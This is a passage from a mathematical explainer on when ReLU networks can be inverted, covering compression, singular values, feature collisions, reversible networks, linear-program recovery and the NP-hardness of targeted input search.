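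There is less support for a link between compression and accuracy. Goldfeld and colleagues trained one of the tanh networks with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal (matrices that preserve lengths), and the compression almost disappeared. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. Of the twenty entries in Geiger's survey, five found no compression and nine had mixed results. He found the evidence against a causal link between compression and accuracy on new data more convincing than the evidence for one. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the problem of infinite values by studying neurons with only two possible values, and also concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better performance on new data.

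Even crude records of a layer's activations can identify the input when the set of candidates is small. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and recorded only whether each activation was above or below zero. At every hidden layer and every stage of training, the entropy of these records was close to the maximum possible for the 10,000 validation images, so almost every image had its own record. But the network is not injective over all possible images, because its last hidden layer has only 128 neurons, and no continuous function can map 784 independent pixel values to 128 numbers without giving some different inputs the same output.

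### How stable the inverse is

Singular values measure compression without bins or noise. Within one linear region, the network computes Ax + c, where A is the product of the weight matrices after we set the rows of the off neurons to zero. The matrix A stretches some directions and shrinks others. Its smallest singular value, σ, is the factor for the direction that it shrinks most, so

length of A(x − y) ≥ σ × length of (x − y).

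If σ is zero, the network erases at least one direction in that region. If σ is positive, it erases nothing there, but an error in the output can grow by a factor of up to 1/σ in the recovered input. In the opening example σ is 0.000001, so an output error of 0.000001 shifts the recovered input by 1.

*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) shows how switching neurons off can reduce the smallest singular value, σ. Suppose a layer with two inputs has three neurons with the rows (1, 0), (1, 0.01) and (0, 1). When all three are on, σ is 1. If the third switches off, the first two rows still span the plane, so the input can in principle be recovered. But these rows are almost parallel, so the second input has to be recovered from the small difference between the two neurons' outputs. σ drops to about 0.007, and errors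 can grow by a factor of about 140.

Behrmann and colleagues prove in general that at least one singular value must be small when the remaining rows have little in common with a deleted one. They then measured singular values in small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. In the two layers they examined for this effect, the ReLU made the singular values only slightly smaller, because these layers had enough redundant neurons. Across several layers, however, the small singular values shrank considerably while the largest grew.

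Removing a direction can make the rest of the inverse more stable. In a thinner network, the fifth layer removed the directions with the smallest singular values, which reduced the ratio between the largest and smallest remaining singular values. The remaining directions were easier to invert, but the network became insensitive to more changes in the input. Leaky ReLU layers keep every direction, but their inverse is less stable.

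Singular values describe one region at a time, so they cannot prove that a whole network is injective. The folded line from the first section has a singular value of 2 on both sides of the fold, yet it maps pairs of inputs on opposite sides to the same output.

### Different images with the same features

Behrmann and colleagues also produced clear cases of erasure. They altered an image of a handwritten 3 in two ways, so that one version looked like a 6 and the other like a 4. All three images gave exactly the same values in the 100 ReLU neurons of a trained network's first layer, so the outputs of every later layer, including the network's answer, were also identical.

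Much of this erasure would happen even without the ReLU. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a matrix with 100 rows leaves at least 684 independent directions in which the image can change without affecting any neuron, as long as the pixels stay in their allowed range. The neurons that are off allow further changes.

Behrmann and colleagues trained a second network with a wider first layer of 3,500 neurons, about 4.5 per pixel. Whether this layer erases anything noticeable depends on the image, which a yes-or-no answer about injectivity doesn't show. When at least 784 of its neurons were on, they generally determined the image completely. With fewer than about 723 on, the set of inputs with the same activations was unbounded. In between, the inequalities from the off neurons sometimes bounded this set. In the first experiments on these bounded sets, the active neurons already fixed the image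 so closely that any remaining changes were invisible.

Li, Zhang and Malik, in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (2019), give the general rule for one layer. If the layer has d inputs and only k < d of its neurons are on, the inputs with the same output form a convex set, typically of at least d − k dimensions. Off neurons can only limit how far the set extends. For a deeper layer, the set consists of activations of the previous layer, most of which may not be produced by any image. Li and colleagues therefore searched over images directly and accepted features that were nearly equal.

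Li and colleagues' method starts from one image and adjusts it to match a target image at the neurons that are on for the target, while pushing one of the off neurons as far below zero as possible. Repeating this with different off neurons gives several images, which serve as the corners of a set. Any weighted average of the corners should have similar features. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, they chose a 7 as the target and started from a different image. None of the resulting corners looked like a 7, but the network classified all 2,000 random averages of the corners as 7, with a reported confidence of 1.0.

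They repeated the test on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They built the altered images from patches of real photographs so that people could see the differences more easily. Starting from a picture of a church, they found images whose features nearly matched those of a cleaver. The network classified every sample from this set as a cleaver, with an average confidence of 0.80. The corners were about a quarter as far apart as two typical ImageNet pictures.

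These nearly equal features could mean that the network erased the differences between the images, or that it shrank them so much that the classification did not change. The identical features in the 3, 6 and 4 example are stronger evidence of erasure. Both experiments show that a large, visible change to an image can leave the classification the same. This is the reverse of the better-known adversarial examples, where a tiny change alters the classification.

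Recent work treats the search for collisions as a problem in its own right, using layers whose inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) analyses the simplest attack, which flips one sign of a random input and succeeds if no output changes. If each of P outputs is unchanged by a flip with probability J, an input with N signs has N × J^P successful flips on average. With 10,000 signs, 10,000 outputs and J = 0.99, that is about 2 × 10^−40, so the attack will almost certainly fail. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) describes a more deliberate method, which gives two inputs opposite signs in a first block of positions to ensure that they differ. In every later position, both inputs get the same sign, chosen to raise the smaller of each neuron's two sums, one for each input. The aim is to bring both sums past the threshold at every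 neuron.

### Accurate classification without erasure

A classifier with 1,000 scores must eventually merge images. Whether it has to do so in its earlier layers is an empirical question, which Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, answered by building a network that cannot. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

new a = b, new b = a + F(b).

F is a small network of convolutions and ReLUs and does not need to be invertible. The block passes b on unchanged, so we can compute F(b) again and subtract it from the other output to recover a. For example, if F(b) = ReLU(b − 1), a = 5 and b = 3, the block outputs 3 and 5 + 2 = 7. To go back, we read off b = 3, compute F(3) = 2 again and get a = 7 − 2 = 5. Some blocks also rearrange their values, which is just as easy to undo.

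Ordinary networks often reduce an image's resolution by keeping only the largest value in each small square. i-RevNet instead moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which lowers the resolution without reducing the number of values. The network can erase information only after the last block, when it averages over positions in the image, applies a ReLU and reduces the result to 1,000 class scores.

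| Network | Reversible before the final stage | ImageNet error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | no | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, injective | yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, bijective | yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

The injective version matched ResNet, a standard image classifier, but needed about seven times as many parameters. The bijective version was similar in size to ResNet, and its error rate was two percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues did not search widely for better training settings, so reversibility may reduce accuracy by less than this gap. The result shows that a network can classify well without discarding information layer by layer, but it does not show how much ordinary networks discard.

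The bijective network still compresses its input, in that images of the same class move closer together relative to the others, even though each image keeps its own features. Jacobsen and colleagues tested simple classifiers on the features at each depth, and the classifiers' accuracy rose from layer to layer much as it does in ResNet. With 100 classes, accuracy fell noticeably only when the classifiers used about 200 or fewer dimensions of the final features.

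They also computed the singular values of the whole reversible part around a typical image. The 1,000 largest accounted for 80% of the sum of squares, and the 10,000 largest for 97%. An input image has 150,528 values, so the remaining 140,000 or so directions account for only 3%. The network stretches them about sixty times less, in root-mean-square terms, than the top thousand. Yet running ImageNet pictures forwards and then backwards reproduced them with an average relative error of about 0.000003. The exact formula for each block keeps rounding errors small when it starts from the features the network computed. A slight change to those features in an unfavourable direction could alter the recovered image far more.

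### Rebuilding images from their features

Before reversible classifiers existed, researchers reconstructed images from ordinary classifiers' activations to find out what information the classifiers retained. As Jacobsen and colleagues describe this work, Mahendran and Vedaldi used gradient descent to adjust an image until its activations matched those recorded from the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to turn activations back into images. Both pairs found it harder to recover images from deeper layers, and many took this as evidence that networks progressively discard information.

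Both methods rely on a prior, an assumption about what images look like. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) explains why the first method needs one. Many images generally match the target features, so the result depends on the starting point, the path of the search and a hand-designed preference for natural-looking images. *Readout Representation* (2025) accordingly defines feature inversion as finding the set of all inputs whose features come closest to the target.

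Suppose a layer records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, whose true values are 9 and 1. Every pair that adds up to 10 fits. A preference for smooth images selects 5 and 5, which looks plausible but is wrong. Suppose we instead train a network to reconstruct the pair with the smallest average squared error. If 9 and 1 occurs as often in the training images as 1 and 9, the network also outputs 5 and 5. If the brighter pixel is nearly always on the left, it outputs something close to 9 and 1. That output is nearly right, but the order of the pixels came from the training images, because the layer had erased it.

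A good reconstruction can therefore overstate what the features contain. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) treats reconstruction quality as a direct measure of how much information an image encoder preserves. Its example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and turns a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels into 14 × 14 × 768 numbers. Input and output both have 150,528 values, so the encoder doesn't have to erase anything for lack of room. But the reconstruction network has learned what photographs usually look like, so it can fill in details missing from the features, as in the example of the brighter pixel on the left.

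A poor reconstruction is also ambiguous, because the network may have erased the information or the search may have failed to recover it. The bijective i-RevNet preserves every detail of an image before its final stage, but it has many small singular values, so visibly different images can have almost the same features. A gradient search could match those features closely and still return the wrong image, even though the exact inverse formula recovers the right one.

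## What piecewise linearity makes easy

An i-RevNet block is designed to have an explicit formula for its inverse. An ordinary ReLU network has no such formula, but if we know the activation pattern of the unknown input, we can find an input that produces the chosen output by solving a linear program. The activation pattern has one bit per hidden neuron, which records whether that neuron is active.

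Sometimes the output supplies part of it. Lei and colleagues study generative networks that apply a ReLU after every layer, including the last. In the complete output of such a network, a positive entry shows that its neuron was on, and a zero shows that it was off. For a single layer, the output x then turns into conditions on the unknown input z:

wᵢ · z + bᵢ = xᵢ wherever xᵢ > 0,

wᵢ · z + bᵢ ≤ 0 wherever xᵢ = 0.

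Here wᵢ is row i of the weight matrix and bᵢ is the bias of neuron i. These conditions form a linear program, and their solutions form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces. This polytope may extend to infinity.

For a ReLU layer with no bias and weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output (0, 2, 1) gives two equations for the input (z₁, z₂), z₂ = 2 and z₁ + z₂ = 1, so the input was (−1, 2). The output (0, 2, 0) gives only the equation z₂ = 2 and the inequalities z₁ ≤ 0 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0. Any z₁ ≤ −2 satisfies them, so (−2, 2), (−3, 2) and (−1000, 2) all produce this output.

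Any of these answers will do for a targeted search if the network has only this layer. If other layers come before it, having many candidates is a problem because each one leads to a different linear program for the layer below, and most of those programs may have no solution.

### Running a random network backwards

The problem disappears when every layer's conditions have exactly one solution. Lei and colleagues prove that this usually happens if the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, there is no bias, and every layer has at least 2.1 times as many outputs as inputs.

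The proof works by counting equations. If the input has k entries, about half of the 2.1k neurons in the first layer are on, and each of these gives one linear equation in the input, for about 1.05k equations in total. Any k of them almost surely have a single common solution, which must be the input. The same argument applies to every later layer, because the vector that enters a layer depends only on earlier weights and is independent of that layer's weights. The input can therefore be recovered by solving one system of linear equations per layer, starting from the output.

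The probability of failure falls exponentially with k, but slowly at a ratio of 2.1. With 1,000 inputs and 2,100 neurons, the number of active neurons averages 1,050 with a standard deviation of about 23, so fewer than 1,000 are active in about 1.4% of draws. With 100 inputs and 210 neurons, the failure rate is about 22%. Raising the ratio to 3 lowers that rate to below one in 100 million.

A layer with fewer than twice as many outputs as inputs typically gives fewer equations than unknowns. *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* (Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that a factor of 2 is necessary for exact recovery from a single random layer. Below that, the output does not contain enough information to determine the input, so more computing power would not help.

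### Why all inputs at once need a much wider layer

A ratio just above 2 is enough here because we choose the input before drawing the weights. The threshold for injectivity is higher, near 6.7, because injectivity must hold for every input. Lei and colleagues state their lemma as a result about injectivity, but its proof fixes one input and then draws the weights. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) explains that a ratio of 2.1 lets us invert a layer about a given point but does not make the layer injective.

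The earlier layer, with 1,000 inputs and 2,100 neurons, divides the input space into more than 2^2,000 linear regions. Flipping the sign of a row of the random weight matrix doesn't change the row's distribution, so all on/off patterns are equally likely, and on average about 1.4% of the regions have fewer than 1,000 active neurons. An input chosen before the weights are drawn has about a 98.6% chance of avoiding these bad regions. But someone who has seen the weights can choose an input from any of the bad regions, and there are an enormous number of them.

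A wider layer has a smaller share of bad regions. For n inputs and m neurons (with m more than 2n), let H be the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability n/m. The layer has roughly 2^(mH) regions, and a fraction of roughly 2^(−m(1−H)) are bad. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of bad regions,

2^(m(2H − 1)).

This tends to zero when H is below 1/2, which requires a ratio above about 9.09. That threshold is almost exactly the 9.091 that Paleka and Clum proved sufficient for injectivity.

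The true threshold is lower because bad regions come in clusters. At a ratio of 7, the expected number of bad regions still grows like 2^(1.28n), but by Xie's theorem the probability that a layer has any tends to zero. The average is large because rare weight matrices have enormous numbers of bad regions.

### Noisy outputs

Observed outputs are rarely exact, so suppose each entry xᵢ may be wrong by up to ε. An entry above ε must come from an active neuron, so Lei and colleagues require wᵢ · z to be within ε of it. For smaller entries, they require only that wᵢ · z is at most xᵢ + ε, because the neuron may have been on or off. If ε is unknown, their algorithm starts with a small guess and increases it by a fixed factor until the linear program has a solution.

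The error can grow at every layer. Both the true vector and the recovered one match the observed active entries to within ε, so their products with the active rows differ by at most 2ε. Suppose that the active rows stretch every vector by a factor of at least c, measuring a vector by its largest entry. The recovered vector is then wrong by at most 2ε/c, and this error becomes the noise for the layer below. After d layers the bound is

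(2/c)^d × ε.

With ten layers, the error can be 1,024 times the noise if c = 1 and about a million times the noise if c = 1/2. Lei and colleagues prove that the bound holds with high probability for random layers with an expansion ratio of at least 5, if the noise is small enough that the active entries can be distinguished from it. The bound uses the worst case at every layer, so typical errors may be much smaller.

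Misjudging a single neuron can do more damage than the noise itself. If the method treats an inactive neuron as active, it adds a false equation, and the linear program may have no solution. Lei and colleagues therefore propose a version that never decides which neurons were on. It requires wᵢ · z ≤ xᵢ + ε for every neuron, which is valid in both states, and maximises

the sum of max(0, xᵢ) × (wᵢ · z) over all neurons.

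This pushes the product for each large output up towards its limit and gives little weight to small outputs. For the three-row layer above and the exact output (0, 2, 1), the program maximises 2z₂ + (z₁ + z₂) subject to z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 2 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. The maximum is 5, at the correct input (−1, 2). When the output has no noise, the program's solutions are exactly the inputs that produce that output.

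### How the method did in tests

Lei and colleagues compared their linear programs with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a guessed input to bring the network's output closer to the target. On random networks with 20 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 500 outputs, they ran 200 recoveries at each noise level. The two approaches had similar median errors, which grew almost in proportion to the noise, but gradient descent produced more outliers.

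A second test used no noise. The hidden layer had 250 neurons and the output 600, while the number of inputs varied. A run succeeded if the relative error was at most 0.001. Both approaches always succeeded with few inputs. Gradient descent failed every time from 60 inputs on, while the linear programs succeeded every time until the number of inputs reached 109. Counting equations predicts roughly this limit, because about 125 of the 250 hidden neurons are on, give or take eight, so failures should appear as the number of inputs approaches 125. Gradient descent had done slightly better in an earlier paper, which measured the output differently.

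The most practical test used a trained generator that turns a code of 20 numbers into a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit, through one hidden layer. Most of the pixels are black, and only the non-zero ones, about 70 to 100 per digit, give equations, so Lei and colleagues kept the hidden layer at 60 neurons. The linear programs usually recovered the code accurately from noisy pictures, whereas gradient descent got stuck in nearly every run.

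The trained network also made gradient descent much slower. On random networks, gradient descent took about 2 seconds per recovery, compared with 0.6 to 1 second for the fastest of the exact linear programs. On the digit generator, it took 72 seconds, compared with half a second. The trained weights stretch some directions much more than others, so Lei and colleagues had to use very small steps to keep the search from diverging. These results come from one small generator, but they show that the layerwise method doesn't depend entirely on random weights.

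*When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) provides guarantees for trained, fully connected generators. It uses the fact that many hidden neurons are off for any given input. A hidden vector with few non-zero entries has fewer unknowns, so fewer equations may be enough to determine it.

### When gradient descent provably works

Gradient descent also has guarantees on random networks, and unlike the layerwise method it doesn't need to see the whole output. The first came from Hand and Voroninski (2017), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*. Let G be the network and x₀ the unknown code. The search tries to reduce the loss

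L(x) = ½ × (length of G(x) − G(x₀))².

In general, such a loss can have local minima, where every small change increases the loss even though the answer is elsewhere. Hand and Voroninski assume normally distributed weights, no biases, and at least a constant times n log n neurons in each layer with n inputs. With high probability, from every point except those near x₀ and −ρx₀, some direction then reduces the loss. Here ρ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the network gets deeper.

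The exception at −ρx₀ comes from the way ReLU layers treat opposite inputs. A neuron that is on for x₀ is off for −x₀, so the first layer's outputs for the two have no active neurons in common and are at right angles. A wide random layer turns an angle θ between its inputs into an angle with a cosine of about

((π − θ) cos θ + sin θ)/π.

The angle between the two outputs therefore shrinks from 180° to 90° after one layer, about 71° after two and 60° after three. Among the inputs −tx₀ with positive t, the output is closest to the target when t equals the cosine of the final angle (0.32 for two layers and 0.49 for three), and gradient descent can settle at that input.

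Huang, Hand and colleagues fixed this by having the algorithm compare the losses at x and −x before each step and continue from the point with the lower loss. *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (Cocola, 2022) uses the same method. In a two-layer network, the loss at 0.32x₀ is about half the loss at −0.32x₀, so the comparison moves the search to the correct side.

Later work reduced the required widths. The original proof requires that, for any two input vectors, the matrix formed from a random layer's rows that are active for both stays close to its expected value. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that this holds when each layer is wider than the previous one by a constant factor, without the extra logarithmic factor. Cocola then required this condition only for vectors that the earlier layers can produce. These vectors come from a code with k entries, so they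 form a set of at most k dimensions. A layer therefore only has to be wide compared with k, and it may be narrower than the layer before it.

| Source | Method | Required width of a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and Voroninski | gradient descent | constant × n log n, for n neurons in the previous layer |
| Lei and colleagues | linear equations | 2.1 × n |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | gradient descent | n × a polynomial in the depth |
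| Cocola | gradient descent | k × a polynomial in the depth, up to logarithms |

The polynomials are enormous. In Cocola's convergence theorem and the earlier one it extends, the allowed deviation from the average layer shrinks like 1/d⁹⁰ for a network of depth d. The width required by Daskalakis and colleagues' theorem grows at least with the inverse square of this deviation, so going from two layers to three would multiply the required expansion by more than 10³¹. The theorems explain why gradient descent can succeed on wide random networks, but they don't cover any network small enough to build. In experiments, gradient descent often works at ordinary sizes, though Lei and colleagues saw it fail with about four hidden neurons per input.

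Some of the other large factors matter less. Daskalakis and colleagues bound the error in the recovered code by a constant times 2^d times the noise. Cocola points out that such factors come from the scale of the weights. With the usual scaling in these proofs, half the neurons in each layer are off, which halves the squared length of the signal. After ten layers the output is about 32 times shorter than the code, so the same amount of noise matters more. Multiplying all the weights by √2 keeps the length steady and removes the exponential factors from Cocola's theorem.

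### Where layer-by-layer recovery stops

A layer with fewer outputs than inputs leaves some input directions undetermined even when all its neurons are on, so the method has to pass a polytope back to the previous layer instead of a single vector. Cocola's theorem allows such layers because gradient descent adjusts the code without recovering each hidden vector separately. The theorem still assumes random weights and an output that the network produced from some code.

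Partial outputs hide which neurons were on, even in a wide layer. For example, if we know only that two neurons' outputs add up to 3, we can't tell whether both were on. Gradient descent can still work with some partial outputs. Hand and Voroninski's guarantee also applies when we observe enough random linear combinations of the outputs. For a fixed depth, the number needed is proportional to the code length, apart from a logarithmic factor. On partly masked digits, gradient descent alone sometimes got stuck, but Lei and colleagues always got reasonable pictures by alternating gradient steps with their layerwise recovery.

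Targeted search in a classifier has both problems. Suppose the last layer turns 256 hidden values into ten scores, and we want the score for "3" to be the highest. This gives nine inequalities in 256 unknowns, and none of them specifies which hidden neurons should be on.

With two or more layers, the preimage may not be convex. Lei and colleagues give an example with a two-dimensional input. The first layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the second layer subtracts the second hidden value from the first. Both layers apply a ReLU and have no bias. The inputs (−1, 1) and (1, 3) produce the hidden values (1, 0) and (7, 6), so both give the output 1. Their midpoint, (0, 2), produces the hidden values (4, 2) and gives the output 2.

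The preimage of 1 consists of two rays that meet at (−0.2, 0.6). Both hidden neurons are on along the first ray, and the second neuron is off along the other. In the space of hidden values, the solutions form a single ray that starts at (1, 0) and passes through (7, 6). This one ray corresponds to two rays of inputs because the first layer maps every input on the second ray to (1, 0). A linear program can describe either ray of inputs but not both together. Larger networks can have exponentially many linear pieces, and deciding whether any piece contains a solution is NP-hard in general.

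### How many regions there are

The number of regions limits how long it takes to check every piece. With one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat boundary: a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three. The first line divides the plane into two regions. Each new line crosses all the earlier ones (if no two are parallel), so the hundredth passes through 100 regions and splits each of them. This adds up to the 5,051 regions mentioned in the first section: 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100). For m neurons and n inputs, the maximum that Montúfar and colleagues quote is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, j) for j from 0 to n. One hundred neurons give:

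| Inputs | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 |
| 10 | about 19 trillion |
| 100 | 2^100 |

In a deep network, the boundary of a later neuron can bend where it crosses the boundary of an earlier one. Rolnick and Körding use these bends to reconstruct hidden weights. Bending also allows many more regions than a single layer with the same number of neurons can have. In the construction of Montúfar and colleagues, a group of five neurons folds one input coordinate into five segments and maps them all onto the same interval, so whatever the later layers do on that interval is repeated in every segment. With two inputs and ten layers of ten neurons, each of the first nine layers multiplies the number of regions by 5² = 25, and the last layer multiplies it by up to 56. The network can therefore have at least 25⁹ × 56 regions, or about 214 trillion.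 A single layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051.

Networks rarely come close to such numbers without carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that in a large enough cube of input space, a random network with N neurons and n inputs (N at least n) has on average at most

(TN)ⁿ/n! regions per unit of volume.

Depth can enter the formula only through the constant T, which depends on how the weights and biases are distributed. A deep neuron creates many regions only if its value crosses zero many times as the input varies. This requires large weights or precise coordination between neurons, both of which are rare when the weights are random.

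Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on MNIST digits and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two random training images. The count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. During training it fell slightly and then recovered, but it never grew exponentially. Counts were similar when the networks had to memorise random data, a task on which more regions should help. The theorem does not guarantee that counts stay this low, because T could grow during training.

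A plane covers only a small part of the space of images. For 60 neurons and 784 inputs, the theorem's bound is 2^60 (about 10¹⁸) regions per unit of volume, which is also the number of on/off combinations of 60 neurons. The low region counts therefore mainly help a search along a line or in a plane.

### Easy problems with exponentially many regions

A search does not always have to visit the regions one by one. Repeated halving was enough for the folded line, and convexity provides a more general shortcut. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Consider a network with one hidden layer and a single output,

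f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + a_N ReLU(w_N · x + b_N),

in which none of the output weights a₁ to a_N is negative. Each ReLU term is convex, and adding convex functions gives another convex function, so f is convex. Deeper networks stay convex if all the weights after the first layer are non-negative. Such networks are known as input-convex.

An input-convex network can have as many regions as any other network with one hidden layer. For example, ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀) has a different affine formula for each of the 2^100 combinations of signs. Yet a single linear program finds an input with an output of at most c, or proves that none exists. It introduces a new variable tᵢ for each neuron and requires

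tᵢ ≥ 0 and tᵢ ≥ wᵢ · x + bᵢ for every neuron, and a₁t₁ + … + a_N t_N ≤ c.

A variable tᵢ may be larger than the true value of its neuron, but this only makes the sum larger. If the sum is at most c, so is the real output. For 100 neurons and 100 inputs, the program has 200 variables and 201 inequalities, and solving it doesn't require choosing which neurons are on. Linear restrictions on the allowed inputs add more inequalities.

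The method fails if we want an output of at least c. With the last inequality reversed, the variables tᵢ could be arbitrarily large, so the program could return an input whose actual output is tiny. The set of correct inputs can also be split into separate pieces. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, is at most 1 on the single interval from −1 to 1, but at least 1 on two separate intervals, x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1.

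If the inputs are unrestricted, large outputs are easy to find, because we can move far in a direction that turns on a neuron with a positive output weight. But each input usually has to stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. The largest output of a convex network then occurs at a corner of the allowed box, and with 100 inputs the box has 2^100 corners.

For some networks, choosing the right corner is a well-known hard problem. For example, a network can have one input for each node of a graph and add up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of connected nodes, using two ReLU neurons per pair. At a corner, every input is 0 or 1, which splits the nodes into two groups, and the output is the number of connections between the groups. Deciding whether some corner gives an output of at least c is therefore the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-complete. An output of at most c is easy to reach for any c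 ≥ 0, because setting all inputs to 0 gives an output of 0.

Local search can also get stuck on this network. Suppose four nodes form a ring. The corner (1, 1, 0, 0) gives the output 2, and no small change within the box increases it. The best corner is (1, 0, 1, 0), with an output of 4, but reaching it requires moving two inputs across their full range.

Finding an input whose output is exactly c is no harder than finding one whose output is at least c. The linear program gives an input with an output of at most c, if there is one. If we also have an input with an output of at least c, the output must equal c somewhere on the line segment between the two, because it changes continuously. Repeatedly halving the segment closes in on such a point, so the only hard step is finding the input with the larger output.

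## Why targeted search is hard even for reversible networks

A search becomes hard when one output has to take an exact value while another has to be as large as possible. A network with four inputs is enough to show this. It begins by limiting each input x to the range from −1 to 1:

v = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

Below −1 both ReLUs are off, so v = −1. Between −1 and 1 only the first is on, and v = x. Above 1 both are on, and v = (x + 1) − (x − 1) − 1 = 1. From the four limited values the network computes two outputs:

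y₁ = 2v₁ + 5v₂ + 9v₃ + 15v₄,

y₂ = |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + |v₄|.

Because v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) and |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), this is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of eight neurons each.

Suppose we want the output (3, 4). No |vᵢ| can exceed 1, so y₂ = 4 requires every vᵢ to be 1 or −1. We then have to choose a plus or minus sign for each of 2, 5, 9 and 15 so that they add up to 3. With four plus signs the sum is 31, and changing a sign to minus lowers it by twice the number, so the numbers with minus signs must add up to 14. Only 5 and 9 do, so the signs are (+, −, −, +). Every input with x₁ and x₄ at least 1 and x₂ and x₃ at most −1 therefore gives the output (3, 4).

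Either condition is easy to meet alone. The values v = (0, 0, 0, 0.2) give y₁ = 3, and any choice of signs gives y₂ = 4. Together, the two conditions exclude fractions and leave only a choice of signs.

Picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Four numbers allow only 16 choices of signs, but a network of the same design with 100 inputs allows 2^100.

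In the small network, all 16 choices give different values of y₁, so the map is injective on them. Someone who sees y₁ therefore knows that only one choice fits, but still has to find it. In the wide random layers of the last section, the output gave enough linear equations to determine the input. Here there are only two equations for four unknowns, and the answer is unique only because each vᵢ must be 1 or −1.

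The problem is easy for some lists of weights. If the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the binary digits of the target sum show which ones to pick. If the weights are whole numbers with a small total, we can build a table of all the sums we can make from the first weight, then from the first two, and so on. The table doesn't help when all the sums differ, because the n weights must then total at least 2^n − 1 to produce 2^n different sums, and the table becomes exponentially long. A better method splits the list into two halves, lists the sums of each half and looks for a matching pair. This takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is still far too many for 300 weights.

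### The same search in a reversible network

Call this network m. We can place it inside a larger network with six inputs, four in a block a and two in a block b, which computes

(a, b) → (a, b + m(a)).

The larger network maps (a, b) to (a, b + m(a)), which is the same form as an i-RevNet block. Every output (a, c) therefore comes from exactly one input, (a, c − m(a)), and computing that input takes about as much work as running the network forwards. The larger network is also a ReLU network, because pairs of ReLUs can carry a and b through the hidden layers unchanged.

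We can compute a = (1, −1, −1, 1) and b = (0, 0) directly from the complete output (1, −1, −1, 1, 3, 4). But suppose b must be zero and we prescribe only the last two outputs, (3, 4). We then need to find an a with m(a) = (3, 4), which is the subset-sum problem again. The inverse formula doesn't help, because it requires the value of a.

The search is hard only when both restrictions apply:

| Allowed inputs | Prescribed outputs | How to find an input |
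|---|---|---|
| any a and b | last two | choose any a and set b = (3, 4) − m(a) |
| b = 0 | all six | apply the inverse and check that b = 0 |
| b = 0 | last two | solve the subset-sum problem |

The results in the first two rows hold for every bijection with a fast inverse. If all inputs are allowed, we can fill in the missing outputs with any values and run the network backwards. If we know the complete output, there is only one candidate input to check. In the third row, we can use the inverse to test any guess for the four missing outputs, but we still have to find the right one. Practical searches usually limit the inputs and specify only part of the output, since pixels and sensor readings have limited ranges and the condition concerns only a class score or a command.

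The same situation arises in digital logic. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so its output doesn't always determine its inputs. The Toffoli gate is a reversible substitute. It passes two bits on unchanged and flips a third bit if both are 1. When the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which remain as leftovers. *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) showed how a machine can carry out any computation reversibly. The machine records every step, copies the answer to a blank area, and then runs the steps backwards to clear the record. For a function h, this turns (a, 0) into (a, h(a)), which is the block construction with b = 0.

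The input a remains at the end, and for some functions no small reversible circuit could remove it. Suppose h is one-to-one and a small reversible circuit turned (a, 0) into (h(a), 0). Running the circuit backwards would turn (h(a), 0) into (a, 0), so h would be easy to invert. If h is hard to invert, every small reversible circuit for it must therefore leave extra bits alongside h(a), and someone who sees only h(a) lacks the bits needed to run the circuit backwards.

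### Hard networks with simple weights

The subset-sum network is hard only if its weights have many digits. A list of 100 whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums must contain a number with at least 94 binary digits, and networks usually store weights in 32 bits or fewer. Networks built from logical formulas don't need such precision.

The 3SAT problem starts from a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", each with three terms. The task is to decide whether the variables can be made true or false so that every clause holds. Lei and colleagues write true as 1 and false as −1 and use one neuron per clause. For this clause, the neuron is

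ReLU(−z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − 2).

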